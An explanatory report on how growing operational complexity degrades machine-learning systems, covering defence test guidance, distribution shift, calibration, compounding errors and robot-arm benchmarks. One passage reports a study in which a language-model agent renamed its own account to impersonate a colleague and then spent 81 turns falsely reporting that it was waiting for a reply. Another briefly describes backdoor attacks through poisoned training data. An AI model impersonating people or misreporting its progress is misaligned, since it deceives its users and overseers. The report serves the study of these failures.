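# How operational complexity affects machine-learning systems, and how to test for it

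## What are operational complexity and intended performance?

Operational complexity is the number of things in a real operation that can vary, interact or change over time and affect the task. Intended performance is the behaviour and measured level of success that users specify for a system under stated conditions. Developers usually test a machine-learning system on a limited set of examples. The real operation may involve more objects, more actors, longer tasks or worse weather than those examples, and the system may no longer perform as intended. Engineers in defence, robotics, driving and medicine test for this problem, and much of the published guidance comes from defence.

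A US Air Force test that became public in December 2021 is a small example. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program for recognising targets. The program did well on its first data, which came from a sensor used to look for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On this data it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 percent. Defense One reported the remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) relayed the story.

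The angle, the number of missiles and the sensor all changed together. Test designers call each such feature a factor, and the values they try are its levels. Three factors with two levels each make eight combinations. Simpson described two that differ in every factor, so nobody can tell from them which change reduced performance. The cause may also have been an interaction, in which two factors together change performance by more or less than their separate effects predict. For example, the system might have worked with several missiles at the old angle or one missile from overhead, but not with several from overhead. Simpson blamed the training data, which is plausible but doesn't show which of the three factors mattered.

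The evidence is limited in other ways. Simpson did not give the number of images or an exact score for the easier condition. Military Times later reported the 25 percent figure as occurring "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a change of data within a test. The remarks do show poor calibration, meaning poor agreement between the confidence a model reports and how often it is right. A well-calibrated program that reports 90 percent confidence is right about nine times in ten.

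### Trained models and held-out scores

A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. In machine learning, developers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a procedure that adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) calls this procedure the "algorithm" and its result the "model." Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning that a tester could inspect.

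A robot or vehicle has to act repeatedly, whereas a model that labels images gives one answer per image. To choose each action, the robot or vehicle needs a policy, a learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and receives a numerical reward based on how well the task went.

Developers hold back some examples to test whether a model has learned something general or has only fitted its training examples. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the usual share at 10 to 30 percent of the dataset. The model never trains on these examples, so its score on them is a fair estimate of how well it will do on new examples of the same sort.

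The limit lies in "the same sort". A score on held-out data is a weighted average:

score = Σ (share of condition *c* in the data) × (accuracy in condition *c*)

A hypothetical detector is right 96 percent of the time in clear weather and 40 percent of the time in fog. If 95 percent of the images in its dataset show clear weather, its held-out score is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 93 percent. On a coast where half the days are foggy, the same, unchanged detector would score 68 percent. The difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. In this example, a change in the proportion of foggy images alone lowers the score.

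If the data contain no fog at all, the accuracy in fog is unknown, and no reweighting will recover it. If the Air Force's developers had held back a fifth of a dataset of single missiles at oblique angles for testing, the test set would also have contained only single missiles at oblique angles. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force, states that fielded models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. The Department of Defense manual therefore calls for a further, independent test set, which the developers never receive and which deliberately includes examples from outside the training distribution.

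### Intended performance

A usable statement of intended performance has four parts: a behaviour, a metric, a threshold and a set of conditions. For a missile detector, the behaviour might be marking every surface-to-surface missile in an image. The metric might be the share of real missiles it marks, and the threshold might be 90 percent, with no more than one false alarm per hundred images. The conditions might require the detector to meet that threshold with either of two sensors, at any angle from oblique to vertical, and with one to ten missiles in view. Without stated conditions, the Air Force program could count as a success or a failure, depending on which data was used.

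European law similarly ties performance to conditions of use. The EU's AI Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose" (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Performance of an AI system* (Sayssa, 2025) explains that this purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider sets out.

Vaguely worded requirements cause problems even before testing begins. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a requirement that a system detect targets "as well as humans", which could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak or average behaviour.

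A system can also meet its metric and still be worthless. The guidebook's example is a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. Because attacks are so rare, the model is 99.99999 percent accurate, but it will miss every one. Its recall, the share of real attacks that it identifies, is zero. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, cannot be computed because it never raises an alarm.

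Combined scores can hide a trade-off that matters to users. The common F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A missile detector with 90 percent precision and 50 percent recall gets an F1 of 0.64, and so does one with the two figures swapped. The first misses half the missiles, while the second finds nearly all of them but half its alarms are false. Most commanders would prefer one over the other. A good average can also hide rare, severe errors, so the guidebook recommends that testers characterise average and worst-case performance separately, possibly by different methods.

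The P-8A Poseidon, a US Navy patrol aircraft, shows the same problem, though machine learning was not the issue. Adm. Harry Harris, commander of the Pacific Fleet, flew on one in January 2014 and said it was exceeding its key performance parameters, its most important formal requirements, "by a wide margin", according to *Top Weapons Buyer Disputes P-8 Testing Woes* (2014). Australian Aviation reported that Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's head of operational testing, judged the aircraft "not effective for wide area anti-submarine search" based on tests in 2012 and 2013. They could both be right, because key performance parameters cover only what their drafters chose to measure, and an aircraft can exceed all of them while its crew still cannot do one of the jobs the Navy bought it for.

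### Kinds of operational complexity

Operations grow more complex in several ways, and a system that copes with one kind of growth may not cope with another. Seven kinds recur in the evidence:

- Number of objects. An underwater simulator might contain one type of fish in one colour; the sea has hundreds of types of marine life.
- Number of other actors, meaning people, vehicles, animals or machines that make their own moves. Five nearby cars that can each brake, hold their speed or change lane have 3⁵ = 243 joint moves in a single step.
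- Length of task. A longer task needs more correct decisions in a row, and in some tasks one wrong decision puts the goal out of reach.
- Environmental conditions, such as weather, light, terrain and sensor noise.
- Ambiguity of instructions. "Put the red block in the box" has one reading, while "tidy the table" has many, some of which the person giving the order would hate.
- Links to other systems and people. A model's output may feed a second model, or an operator at the end of a long shift who has to decide whether to trust it.
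- Adversaries who adapt. Fog does not change because a detector has learned to see through it, but an opponent who learns what the detector responds to can build decoys.

The phrase "in ways that matter to the task" in the definition excludes much of what is present in an operation. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor et al., 2023) compares chess with driving. A street holds thousands of kinds of object and a chessboard very few, but if the car only has to move forward one yard, the street hardly matters, and beating a good opponent at chess is far harder. In the paper's maze example, raising the number of paths from two to ten makes the task more complex if only one path leads out, but no more challenging if all of them do. Adding a boulder can even make the task easier by blocking a wrong turn. Formal measures of complexity therefore have to account for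 the task as well as what is present in the operation.

### Complexity, difficulty and novelty

People often use "complexity", "difficulty" and "novelty" interchangeably, which makes test results hard to interpret. Complexity is a property of the operation and describes the full range of what can happen in it. Difficulty is how hard one case is for one system. A case is novel if the training data contained nothing like it. Doctor and colleagues distinguish complexity from difficulty in much the same way, but they use "difficulty" only for the challenge that a particular novelty poses.

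Operational complexity, difficulty and novelty don't always go together. A simple operation can contain a hard case, such as a badly blurred photograph. A new case can be easy, such as a truck in an unfamiliar colour for a detector that relies on shape. Novel cases can also differ in difficulty. Doctor and colleagues show results for a learned controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, trained under one strength of gravity and tested under others. The controller needed a larger network to balance the pole well under stronger gravity, but less so under weaker gravity. Both settings were new, and neither added an object or an actor to the task.

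Complexity can also rise with no new object in view. The same paper discusses planning software for an underwater robot. The robot's simulator gave exactly one sensor reading for each state of the world, but in the open sea many different readings can correspond to the same state. Unmodified software would keep reporting discrepancies and replanning, and the robot could freeze or drift off course. The engineers got the software working by grouping the readings into ranges, which left the planner fewer distinct situations to handle.

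Given these distinctions, the Air Force result seems a less clear example of the effects of complexity. Having several missiles instead of one made the scene more complex, but going from an oblique view to an overhead one just replaced one angle with another. That adds novelty if the training data lacked overhead views, but not complexity. The same applies to the sensor change. If the change in angle or sensor caused most of the failure, the program might have failed just as badly on a single missile, and the remedy would be different data rather than a system that copes better with crowded scenes.

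### Design domains and the two kinds of testing

For a system that acts in the world, the "conditions" part of intended performance is often stated as an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The term is most common in driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft regulations required manufacturers to describe the ODD by its geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and expected traffic and other road users.

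An ODD states the conditions in which a system should work, but only testing can show whether it does. Testers can plot a performance curve by raising one factor level by level and recording the system's score at each level. The failure boundary is the set of conditions at which performance passes from acceptable to unacceptable. Engineers can usually describe an aircraft's failure boundary as a few limits on altitude, speed and weather. However, the Department of Defense guidebook warns that many learned models can perform unacceptably at intermittent points throughout the range of conditions, including the middle. How far a set of tests can rule this out depends on its coverage, which is the share of the relevant conditions, or combinations of conditions, that the tests include.

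Defence organisations divide such tests into developmental and operational testing, according to the National Academies. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are building the system, and checks components, software and their integration against technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing checks whether representative users can accomplish the mission with the system, in conditions as close as possible to real use. For aircraft, the two have traditionally run in sequence, and a system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. The National Academies consider this clear division unsuited to AI, because developers have to keep retraining a fielded model as conditions change, and each new version needs testing.

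The Department of Defense manual, issued in December 2024, sets out operational testing for systems that contain AI. Testers must evaluate the model together with the system's other components and the people who work alongside it, since a model that passes alone may still fail when used with them. The procedures focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as image classifiers commonly do. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI until the department judges the test methods for them mature, so it currently excludes many learned policies and every agent built on a language model.

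## Why does added complexity make a learned system deviate?

Added complexity can make a learned system miss its intended performance in at least seven ways. These often occur together but have different remedies. More training data fixes some of them but doesn't help with others.

### Too few examples of each combination

If an operation has ten factors, such as weather, light, terrain and number of vehicles, and each factor has four levels, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A training set of 100,000 images, each showing a different combination, would lack more than 90 percent of them. Real training sets cover even less because they repeat common cases. They may contain thousands of images taken at noon in clear weather but none that show five vehicles on wet ground on a foggy night.

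Combinations missing from the training data do not always matter. If each factor changes the correct output by a fixed amount, regardless of the other factors, a model has to learn one baseline and three adjustments per factor, or 31 numbers. If pairs of factors also interact, it has to learn nine more numbers for each of the 45 pairs, for a total of 436, which is still far fewer than the million possible combinations. Such a model can be right about a combination that is not in the training data, as long as the data include every level of every factor and every pair of levels that matters. A model needs an example of nearly every combination only if many factors interact at once and in no regular pattern.

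Developers usually can't tell from the training data which of these situations they are in. Doctor and colleagues point out that when data are sparse in a large space, many different models fit them about equally well. Those models may still disagree on any input that falls between the training examples.

A level that is missing altogether is a bigger problem than a missing combination. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) states, for example, that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in that weather. This is too strong as a general rule, since cold that doesn't change the image shouldn't reduce accuracy. But if the cold brings snow, the developers have no evidence about whether the model will be accurate.

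*Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) uses a simulated firefighting mission to show how much the choice of training conditions can matter. Software coordinated ten aircraft by giving each aircraft one of 17 tactics every ten minutes, which allowed 17¹⁰, or about two trillion, possible joint assignments. One coordinator trained only on fires in a coastal Californian town, another only on fires in a European mountain range, and a third on both. Each trained on 150,000 simulated fires, and the fleet never changed.

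The researchers then ran every coordinator on the same 1,000 new fires per scenario. The coordinator trained only on the more forgiving scenario did no better than random tactics in the more demanding one. The coordinator trained only on the demanding scenario kept most of its advantage in the forgiving one. The coordinator trained on both matched each specialist in the specialist's own scenario, so the extra variety did not hurt its performance. But two scenarios are a small sample. The coordinators' inputs also include a code that identifies the scenario, so a specialist tested in the other scenario received a code it had not seen in training. The unfamiliar code may explain part of the drop in performance.

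### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Simple scenes contain coincidences that a model can exploit as shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not reliably in operation. For example, a robot might learn to follow instructions such as "pick up the cup" on tables that only ever hold one object. It can get a perfect score by ignoring the instruction and picking up whatever is there. If someone then puts a cup and a bottle on the table, the robot will pick the right one about half the time, even though it has seen both objects before and only the number of objects has changed.

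Training favours a shortcut whenever it scores better than the feature the developers had in mind. In a hypothetical set of images, missiles nearly always stand on cleared ground, and cleared ground is rarely empty, so the ground alone gives the right answer 98 percent of the time. The missile's shape is often blurred and gives the right answer 92 percent of the time. Because training adjusts parameters to reduce errors, the model will depend mostly on the ground. In a new region, where half the missiles stand in woods and half the clearings are empty, the ground is no better than chance, while shape would still be right 92 percent of the time. Testing on held-out images does not reveal the problem because they contain the same coincidence.

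The shift that makes a shortcut fail can be slow. The National Academies list gradual changes in the landscape shown in satellite images, dirt on sensors and even updates to a sensor's software, and call detecting such shifts a major challenge.

Some correlations are safe for a model to rely on. If missiles could only launch from cleared ground, the ground would be a useful clue everywhere. A shift is also harmless if it affects only features that the model doesn't use. Where developers suspect a shortcut, they can add examples that separate the two features, in this case empty clearings and missiles among trees. Adding more ordinary examples would only reinforce the shortcut, because the two features appear together in them.

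### Accumulated error

A longer task gives a system more chances to fail. If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failed step ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 percent per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the task length at which the success rate falls to *s*:

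n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer. At a given error rate, a user who needs a 99 percent chance of success can ask for only about one sixty-ninth as many steps as a user who accepts 50 percent.

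In practice *p* may not stay constant. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. In each turn the model looked up one word and added its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no errors. To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with one that contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free record, so length did some harm on its own. Models that reason before they answer did not show the effect of earlier errors.

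The formula is also wrong when errors are correlated. If each of a task's 100 steps fails 1 percent of the time, but only because a sensor is faulty all day on one day in a hundred, then 99 percent of tasks succeed, compared with 37 percent if the failures were independent. The average is one failed step per task in both cases. Correlation makes backups less reliable, however. Two detectors that each miss 1 percent of targets will both miss the same target once in 10,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 100 if they have the same blind spot.

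*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the formula in a study of 23,392 runs by ten language models, with mixed results. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks. From that rate, the formula predicts 33 percent success on tasks about four times as long, but the model succeeded on only 22.2 percent. The paper attributes such gaps to correlated errors, because an agent that makes a mistake tends to persist in it. But if one mistake is enough to fail the task, persistence can't lower the success rate any further, whereas a higher error rate on long tasks could. Another model's early failures rose from 2 percent on short tasks to 11 percent on the longest, which suggests that the long tasks were harder from the start.

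Average success across all ten models did not fall unusually fast either. It fell from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 50.5 percent on long ones, while the formula applied to the short-task average gives about 34 percent. This comparison is rough, because applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging the results would give a figure higher than 34 percent.

Recovery is probably the main reason that systems do better than *pⁿ*. If a system repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do harm, its chance of success becomes:

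(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.9, a 100-step task succeeds 90 percent of the time, the same as if the error rate were cut tenfold. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs on 36 tasks by four versions of a command-line agent. In 39 to 44 percent of those runs, the agent had hit an error and repaired it.

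Recovering from a mistake depends on a signal that something is wrong. Most agents tested in *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after a lot of trial and error. They were worse at remembering details and finishing the last steps of a job when no error message prompted them.

Agents can also fail to act on evidence of an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file's location on a company chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else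 and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Because all 95 runs were failures, they don't show how often agents recover.

### Imitation and the square of task length

The *pⁿ* formula counts a task as passed or failed, but a bad step in a physical task can also lead to worse ones. Researchers have studied this most closely in imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. For example, a car might learn from a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. If the car drifts toward the edge, its camera shows a view that was in none of the demonstrations, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

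Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on the resulting cost grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the policy's expected total cost over *T* steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π*) is the expert's. The error rate ε is how often the policy chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert encountered.

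*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why the average number of bad steps can grow with the square of the task length, *T*. If the chance of a mistake at each step is ε, the first mistake happens at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the car is completely lost after that, all *T* − *t* + 1 steps from *t* onward are bad. The average number of bad steps is then roughly εT²/2 when errors are rare. With one error per thousand steps, a 100-step task has an average of 4.9 bad steps, and a 200-step task has 18.8. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

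The bound is tight, meaning that some tasks reach it, but many policies stay well below it. The extra loss depends on how much one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If that amount is never more than *u*, Ross and colleagues show that the total extra loss is at most *uTε*, with ε now measured in the situations that the policy itself reaches. On a wide, straight road, *u* is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to the length of the journey. On a cliff road, one wrong turn can ruin the rest of the journey, so *u* is close to *T* and the bound again grows with *T*².

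Their training method, DAgger, aims to make ε small in those situations. The policy acts, an expert marks the correct action for every situation the policy reached, and the developers add these answers to the data and retrain. After several rounds, the data include situations at the edge of the lane as well as in the middle. This requires an expert willing to label many situations and a safe place for a partly trained policy to make mistakes.

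Researchers have since disagreed about whether imitation can avoid quadratic growth without this help. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid it without further assumptions, even one that can query the expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to task length if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's set of candidate policies includes the expert's, and the policy uses one rule throughout the task. The two results are compatible because the earlier proof lets the correct rule differ at every step, so what a policy learns about step 5 need not help it at step 50. After putting rewards on a common scale, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not make the imitator do worse relative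 to the expert in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game.

Error can grow much faster when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. A policy can't match an expert's steering angle exactly, the way it can match a chess move. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that error can then grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that naturally damps small disturbances. The proof describes a worst case for smooth, deterministic policies. Foster's walking robot also had continuous actions but showed no such growth.

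Simchowitz and colleagues found that imitation can avoid the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. Policies that commit to several actions at once also did better in their simulations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual explanation: making fewer decisions leaves fewer chances for one error to lead to another. But the robot then reacts late to anything that changes while it carries out those actions.

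### Ambiguous perception

A system can also fail because it mistakes noise for a change in the world. The planner of the underwater robot from the previous section (Wilson, McMahon and Aha, 2014) kept replanning at sea for this reason. According to Doctor and colleagues, the robot could complete effectively no nontrivial task until its engineers changed the software. The planner was not a trained model, so more training data would not have helped.

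The engineers' solution, grouping readings into ranges, involves a trade-off over how wide to make each range. Suppose a vehicle checks five readings at a time, each with independent, normally distributed noise. If the planner accepts readings within two standard deviations of the expected value, at least one of the five will fall outside in 21 percent of checks, and the vehicle will replan unnecessarily. At three standard deviations, this happens about once every 75 checks, but the vehicle is slower to notice a weak current or a small leak. Extra sensors make the choice harder, because with fifty readings even the wider range gives a false alarm in 13 percent of checks.

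Different objects can also produce the same reading. If a certain sonar echo comes from a rock 70 percent of the time and from a mine 30 percent of the time, any rule that uses only that echo will be wrong in at least 30 percent of cases. This kind of error grows with the variety of objects in the water. More training on single echoes won't remove it, but a second echo from another angle might. The ambiguity is harmless when the right action is the same for both objects, as it is for a vehicle that only has to steer around anything hard.

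Wilson, McMahon and colleagues later began sea tests of an underwater vehicle that can revise its own goals, in a scenario with an unexpected vessel. They describe the work as preliminary.

### Other actors who respond

People and vehicles react to what a system does, so the system helps create the situations it meets. A driving policy that learns to merge from recordings of human drivers learns how traffic responded to those drivers. If the policy is more hesitant than they were, other drivers may close the gaps in front of it. Its own behaviour then creates traffic situations that its training data do not contain.

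More actors also mean more possible futures. The five cars from the previous section, with their 243 joint moves per step, have more than 14 million possible sequences over three steps. A recording shows only one of those sequences, not what the other drivers would have done if the car had braked. Planning software can simulate the alternatives, but Doctor and colleagues note that programs that sample possible futures become more likely to miss the best one as the number of futures grows, and may choose poor or even absurd moves.

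Opponents are worse than ordinary traffic because they look for the system's weaknesses. A model that fails in 1,000 of the 1,048,576 combinations above will fail about once in a thousand cases if conditions arise at random. An opponent who finds one of those 1,000 combinations, and can arrange it with paint or netting, can make the model fail every time. The National Academies also describe backdoor attacks, in which an opponent tampers with the training data so that a hidden trigger later causes errors. They consider testing for every possible trigger intractable.

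Extra actors are much less of a problem when they do not react to the system. A program that counts ships in satellite images does not change where the ships go, although it may if their captains learn how it counts. Training with other actors who respond realistically also helps, although the policy then depends on how realistic those responses are.

### Omissions from the training objective

Training improves whatever the developers measure, and their measure may leave out something the operation requires. In a simple setting, the omission often makes no difference. For example, a robot trained only to reach for a cup by the shortest path will usually move safely on an otherwise empty table, but it may knock over bottles if ten of them are in the way.

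*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can knock other objects about, complete its task and still get a perfect score on the standard success rate. It therefore adds a stricter measure. A run passes only if the robot completes the task without moving any other object by more than a centimetre, turning one by more than 0.1 radians (about six degrees) or pressing on furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. This criticism concerns evaluation, but the same omission would do more damage in a reward, because training would favour shorter paths even when they disturb other objects.

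Developers can include every goal and still get the weights wrong. Mullins (2024) describes an underwater vehicle that must reach certain points, avoid obstacles and save enough fuel to get to its recovery location. Software that gives saving fuel more weight than safety may choose risky paths.

The reward in the firefighting simulation shows how this can happen. It gives equal weight to burnt area, financial cost, emissions and casualties, each measured as a share of the worst possible outcome in the region. It then subtracts a further 1 if the fire spreads beyond the edge of the map. The death of the region's whole population therefore lowers the reward by 0.25 through the casualty term, while a fire crossing the edge lowers it by four times as much. In most fires, quick containment both protects people and keeps the fire within the map. But if the aircraft had to choose between protecting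 a small town and stopping the fire from crossing the edge, training could teach them to protect the edge. Çetinkaya and colleagues call the measure "notional", and nobody is proposing to use it for real fires.

More training makes this kind of failure worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. Developers can correct the objective or enforce the missing requirement separately, for example with a device that limits how hard a robot arm can push.

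### Confidence that stays high

Poor calibration can hide the errors described above, though it does not cause them. Suppose the hypothetical fog-prone detector from the previous section reports 93 percent confidence for every image. It is well calibrated on its original data, where its accuracy is also 93 percent. On the foggy coast it still reports 93 percent but is right only 68 percent of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger in the Air Force program.

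Confidence can stay high because of how a classifier calculates it. A simple classifier with two possible answers computes a score *s* for each image and converts it into a probability:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The model's confidence depends on a score, which reflects how far the image lies to one side of the dividing line the model has learned, not whether the training data contained anything similar. A score of 0 gives 50 percent confidence, a score of 2 gives 88 percent and a score of 6 gives 99.8 percent. A very strange image can lie far from the line, and the model will then report near certainty. The National Academies state that AI models cannot reliably detect when an input comes from outside their training data.

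Errors made with high confidence undermine a common safeguard, in which people review only the cases where the model reports low confidence. If operators check only images with confidence below 80 percent, they will never check the foggy ones from this detector. These errors also make accumulated error worse, because an agent or robot will not correct a mistake it has not detected.

Confidence scores can remain reliable under some shifts. Some changes, such as a slight blur, can push images toward the dividing line, which lowers the reported confidence as it should. The detector would also stay calibrated on the foggy coast if it reported its true accuracy in each kind of weather, 96 percent in clear and 40 percent in fog, because only the proportions of clear and foggy weather have changed. Developers can aim for this by checking calibration separately in each condition, but they need images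 with known answers from every condition. In the field, those answers may take weeks to arrive, and developers may never learn that a missile was a decoy.

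## What do experiments show when complexity is raised in steps?

The causes above suggest that a learned system will do worse as an operation grows more complex, but not how much worse or how suddenly. To find out, researchers raise the complexity gradually and measure performance at each level, keeping the rest of the task as constant as they can. Many of these experiments use robot arms, since it is easy to put another object on a table or add another step to an instruction.

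The arms run on vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several studies test the same policies, in particular π0 and the newer π0.5, both from the company Physical Intelligence.

### More objects

*Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) tested five policies on six tasks, such as lifting a can or stacking cubes, in 6,000 simulated scenes. Each scene contained 1 to 12 distractors, objects that play no part in the task. The success rate of the best policy, CogACT, fell from 74.3 percent in the original scenes to 48.0 percent with distractors. π0 fell from 71.1 to 47.0 percent, and SpatialVLA from 58.7 to 24.0 percent. Of the two policies that attempted only some of the tasks, OpenVLA fell from 53.3 to 26.2 percent and Octo from 17.3 to 11.7 percent.

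The researchers had discarded scenes in which distractors hid more than half of the target or left no way to grasp it, so impossible tasks don't explain the drop. They also tested a real arm with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 distractors, and its success also tended to fall as distractors were added.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus et al., 2026) examines more closely how success changes with the number of objects right next to the target. Five policies each tried to pick up an object in 1,000 simulated scenes, none of which they had trained on. DreamZero did best, succeeding in 18.0 percent of scenes, followed by MolmoAct2 (17.2), π0.5 (14.1), π0-FAST (8.2) and π0 (2.8). Success fell almost steadily as the number of nearby distractors rose, and with five or more it was less than half the rate with none. The five policies ranked in the same order in 295 runs on real robot arms.

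In dense scenes, the robot failed mainly by going for the wrong object. The researchers sorted 611 runs by outcome. In 157 of them, the robot touched or grasped something other than the target, while in only 26 it aimed for the target but failed because it hit a distractor. Once more than one object stood near the target, wrong choices accounted for almost all of the drop in success, so better collision avoidance would have helped these policies very little.

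Guru and colleagues suspect that the policies did worse in clutter because their training data had too few crowded scenes. All five policies had learned from DROID, a large collection of demonstrations on real robot arms. In a sample of 396 of those demonstrations, only 9.3 percent had five or more objects near the target, and 63 percent had two or fewer. These figures fit the explanation, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a policy on more crowded scenes. They also tested TiPToP, which combines a vision-language model with a conventional motion planner. It succeeded nearly twice as often as the best learned policy but also got much worse with clutter. TiPToP also relies on a learned model to recognise objects, so its decline doesn't show that the problem lies outside learning.

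The RoboPRO benchmark from Li and colleagues, which uses a stricter measure of success, gave a different curve. They placed 6 to 15 obstacles in the path a simulated two-armed robot would normally take. Three policies each attempted 80 tasks 20 times on clean surfaces and 20 times on cluttered ones, which gave 1,600 runs per policy in each condition.

| Policy | Success, clean → cluttered | Success without a collision | Runs with a collision |
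|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% → 61% | 66% → 48% | 12% → 32% |
| π0 | 60% → 47% | 56% → 33% | 15% → 45% |
| X-VLA | 50% → 40% | 47% → 28% | 9% → 39% |

Most of the drop in success came at the lowest obstacle density. With six obstacles, the collision-free success rate was already 16 points lower than on a clean surface for π0.5 and 21 points lower for X-VLA. From 6 to 15 obstacles, both policies' success rates varied little, while collisions rose slightly, to 37 and 38 percent of runs. π0.5 did better than X-VLA at every density, so a test on clean surfaces would have ranked them correctly.

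The plateau is less certain than it looks. Li and colleagues did not test one to five obstacles, so success may have dropped at the first obstacle or declined gradually up to the sixth. Each policy had only 160 runs at each density, so a success rate near 48 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The policies had also trained on scenes with 6 to 15 obstacles, and the success rate of a policy trained on no more than six might keep falling as obstacles are added.

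### Longer tasks and vaguer instructions

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks, ten times each. For most of the policies, success fell as the number of objects on the table rose. The paper also gives each task a difficulty score, which is the number of subtasks plus a weight for the hardest skill involved. For example, recognising a colour adds nothing, while turning an object the right way up adds three.

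| Policy | Simple (64 tasks) | Moderate (39 tasks) | Complex (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| π0-FAST | 20.2% | 13.3% | 2.9% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 8.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| π0 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0% |
| PaliGemma | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0% |

Every policy did worst on the complex tasks, but two did slightly better on moderate tasks than on simple ones. With partial credit for each stage it completed, π0.5 scored 44 percent on complex tasks, which is higher than its success rate on them.

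Difficulty here combines a task's length with the skill it requires. When Yang and colleagues grouped the tasks by number of subtasks alone, success again fell with length, except that π0.5 succeeded in about 20 percent of runs with seven subtasks and in none at the neighbouring lengths. One task, in which the robot puts cubes and blocks into a bin, dominated the seven-subtask group. Each pick is much like the last and no step depends on an earlier one, so the task is long without being very complicated. The samples are also small. With ten runs, a success rate near 50 percent for a single task is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, and the researchers recommend at least 100 runs for conclusions about individual tasks.

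Li and colleagues compared 60 tasks that need one skill, such as putting a mouse on a pad, with 20 that chain two to four skills, such as opening a cabinet, taking something out and closing it again. The policy π0.5 had a success rate 21 percentage points lower on the chained tasks. Its overall rate was 66 percent, which implies about 71 percent on single-skill tasks and 50 percent on chained ones. If each skill in a chain succeeded independently 71 percent of the time, chains of two would succeed 50 percent of the time and chains of three 36 percent. The policy therefore did no worse than the simple formula for accumulated error predicts, and probably somewhat better, unless the chained skills were easier than the single ones.

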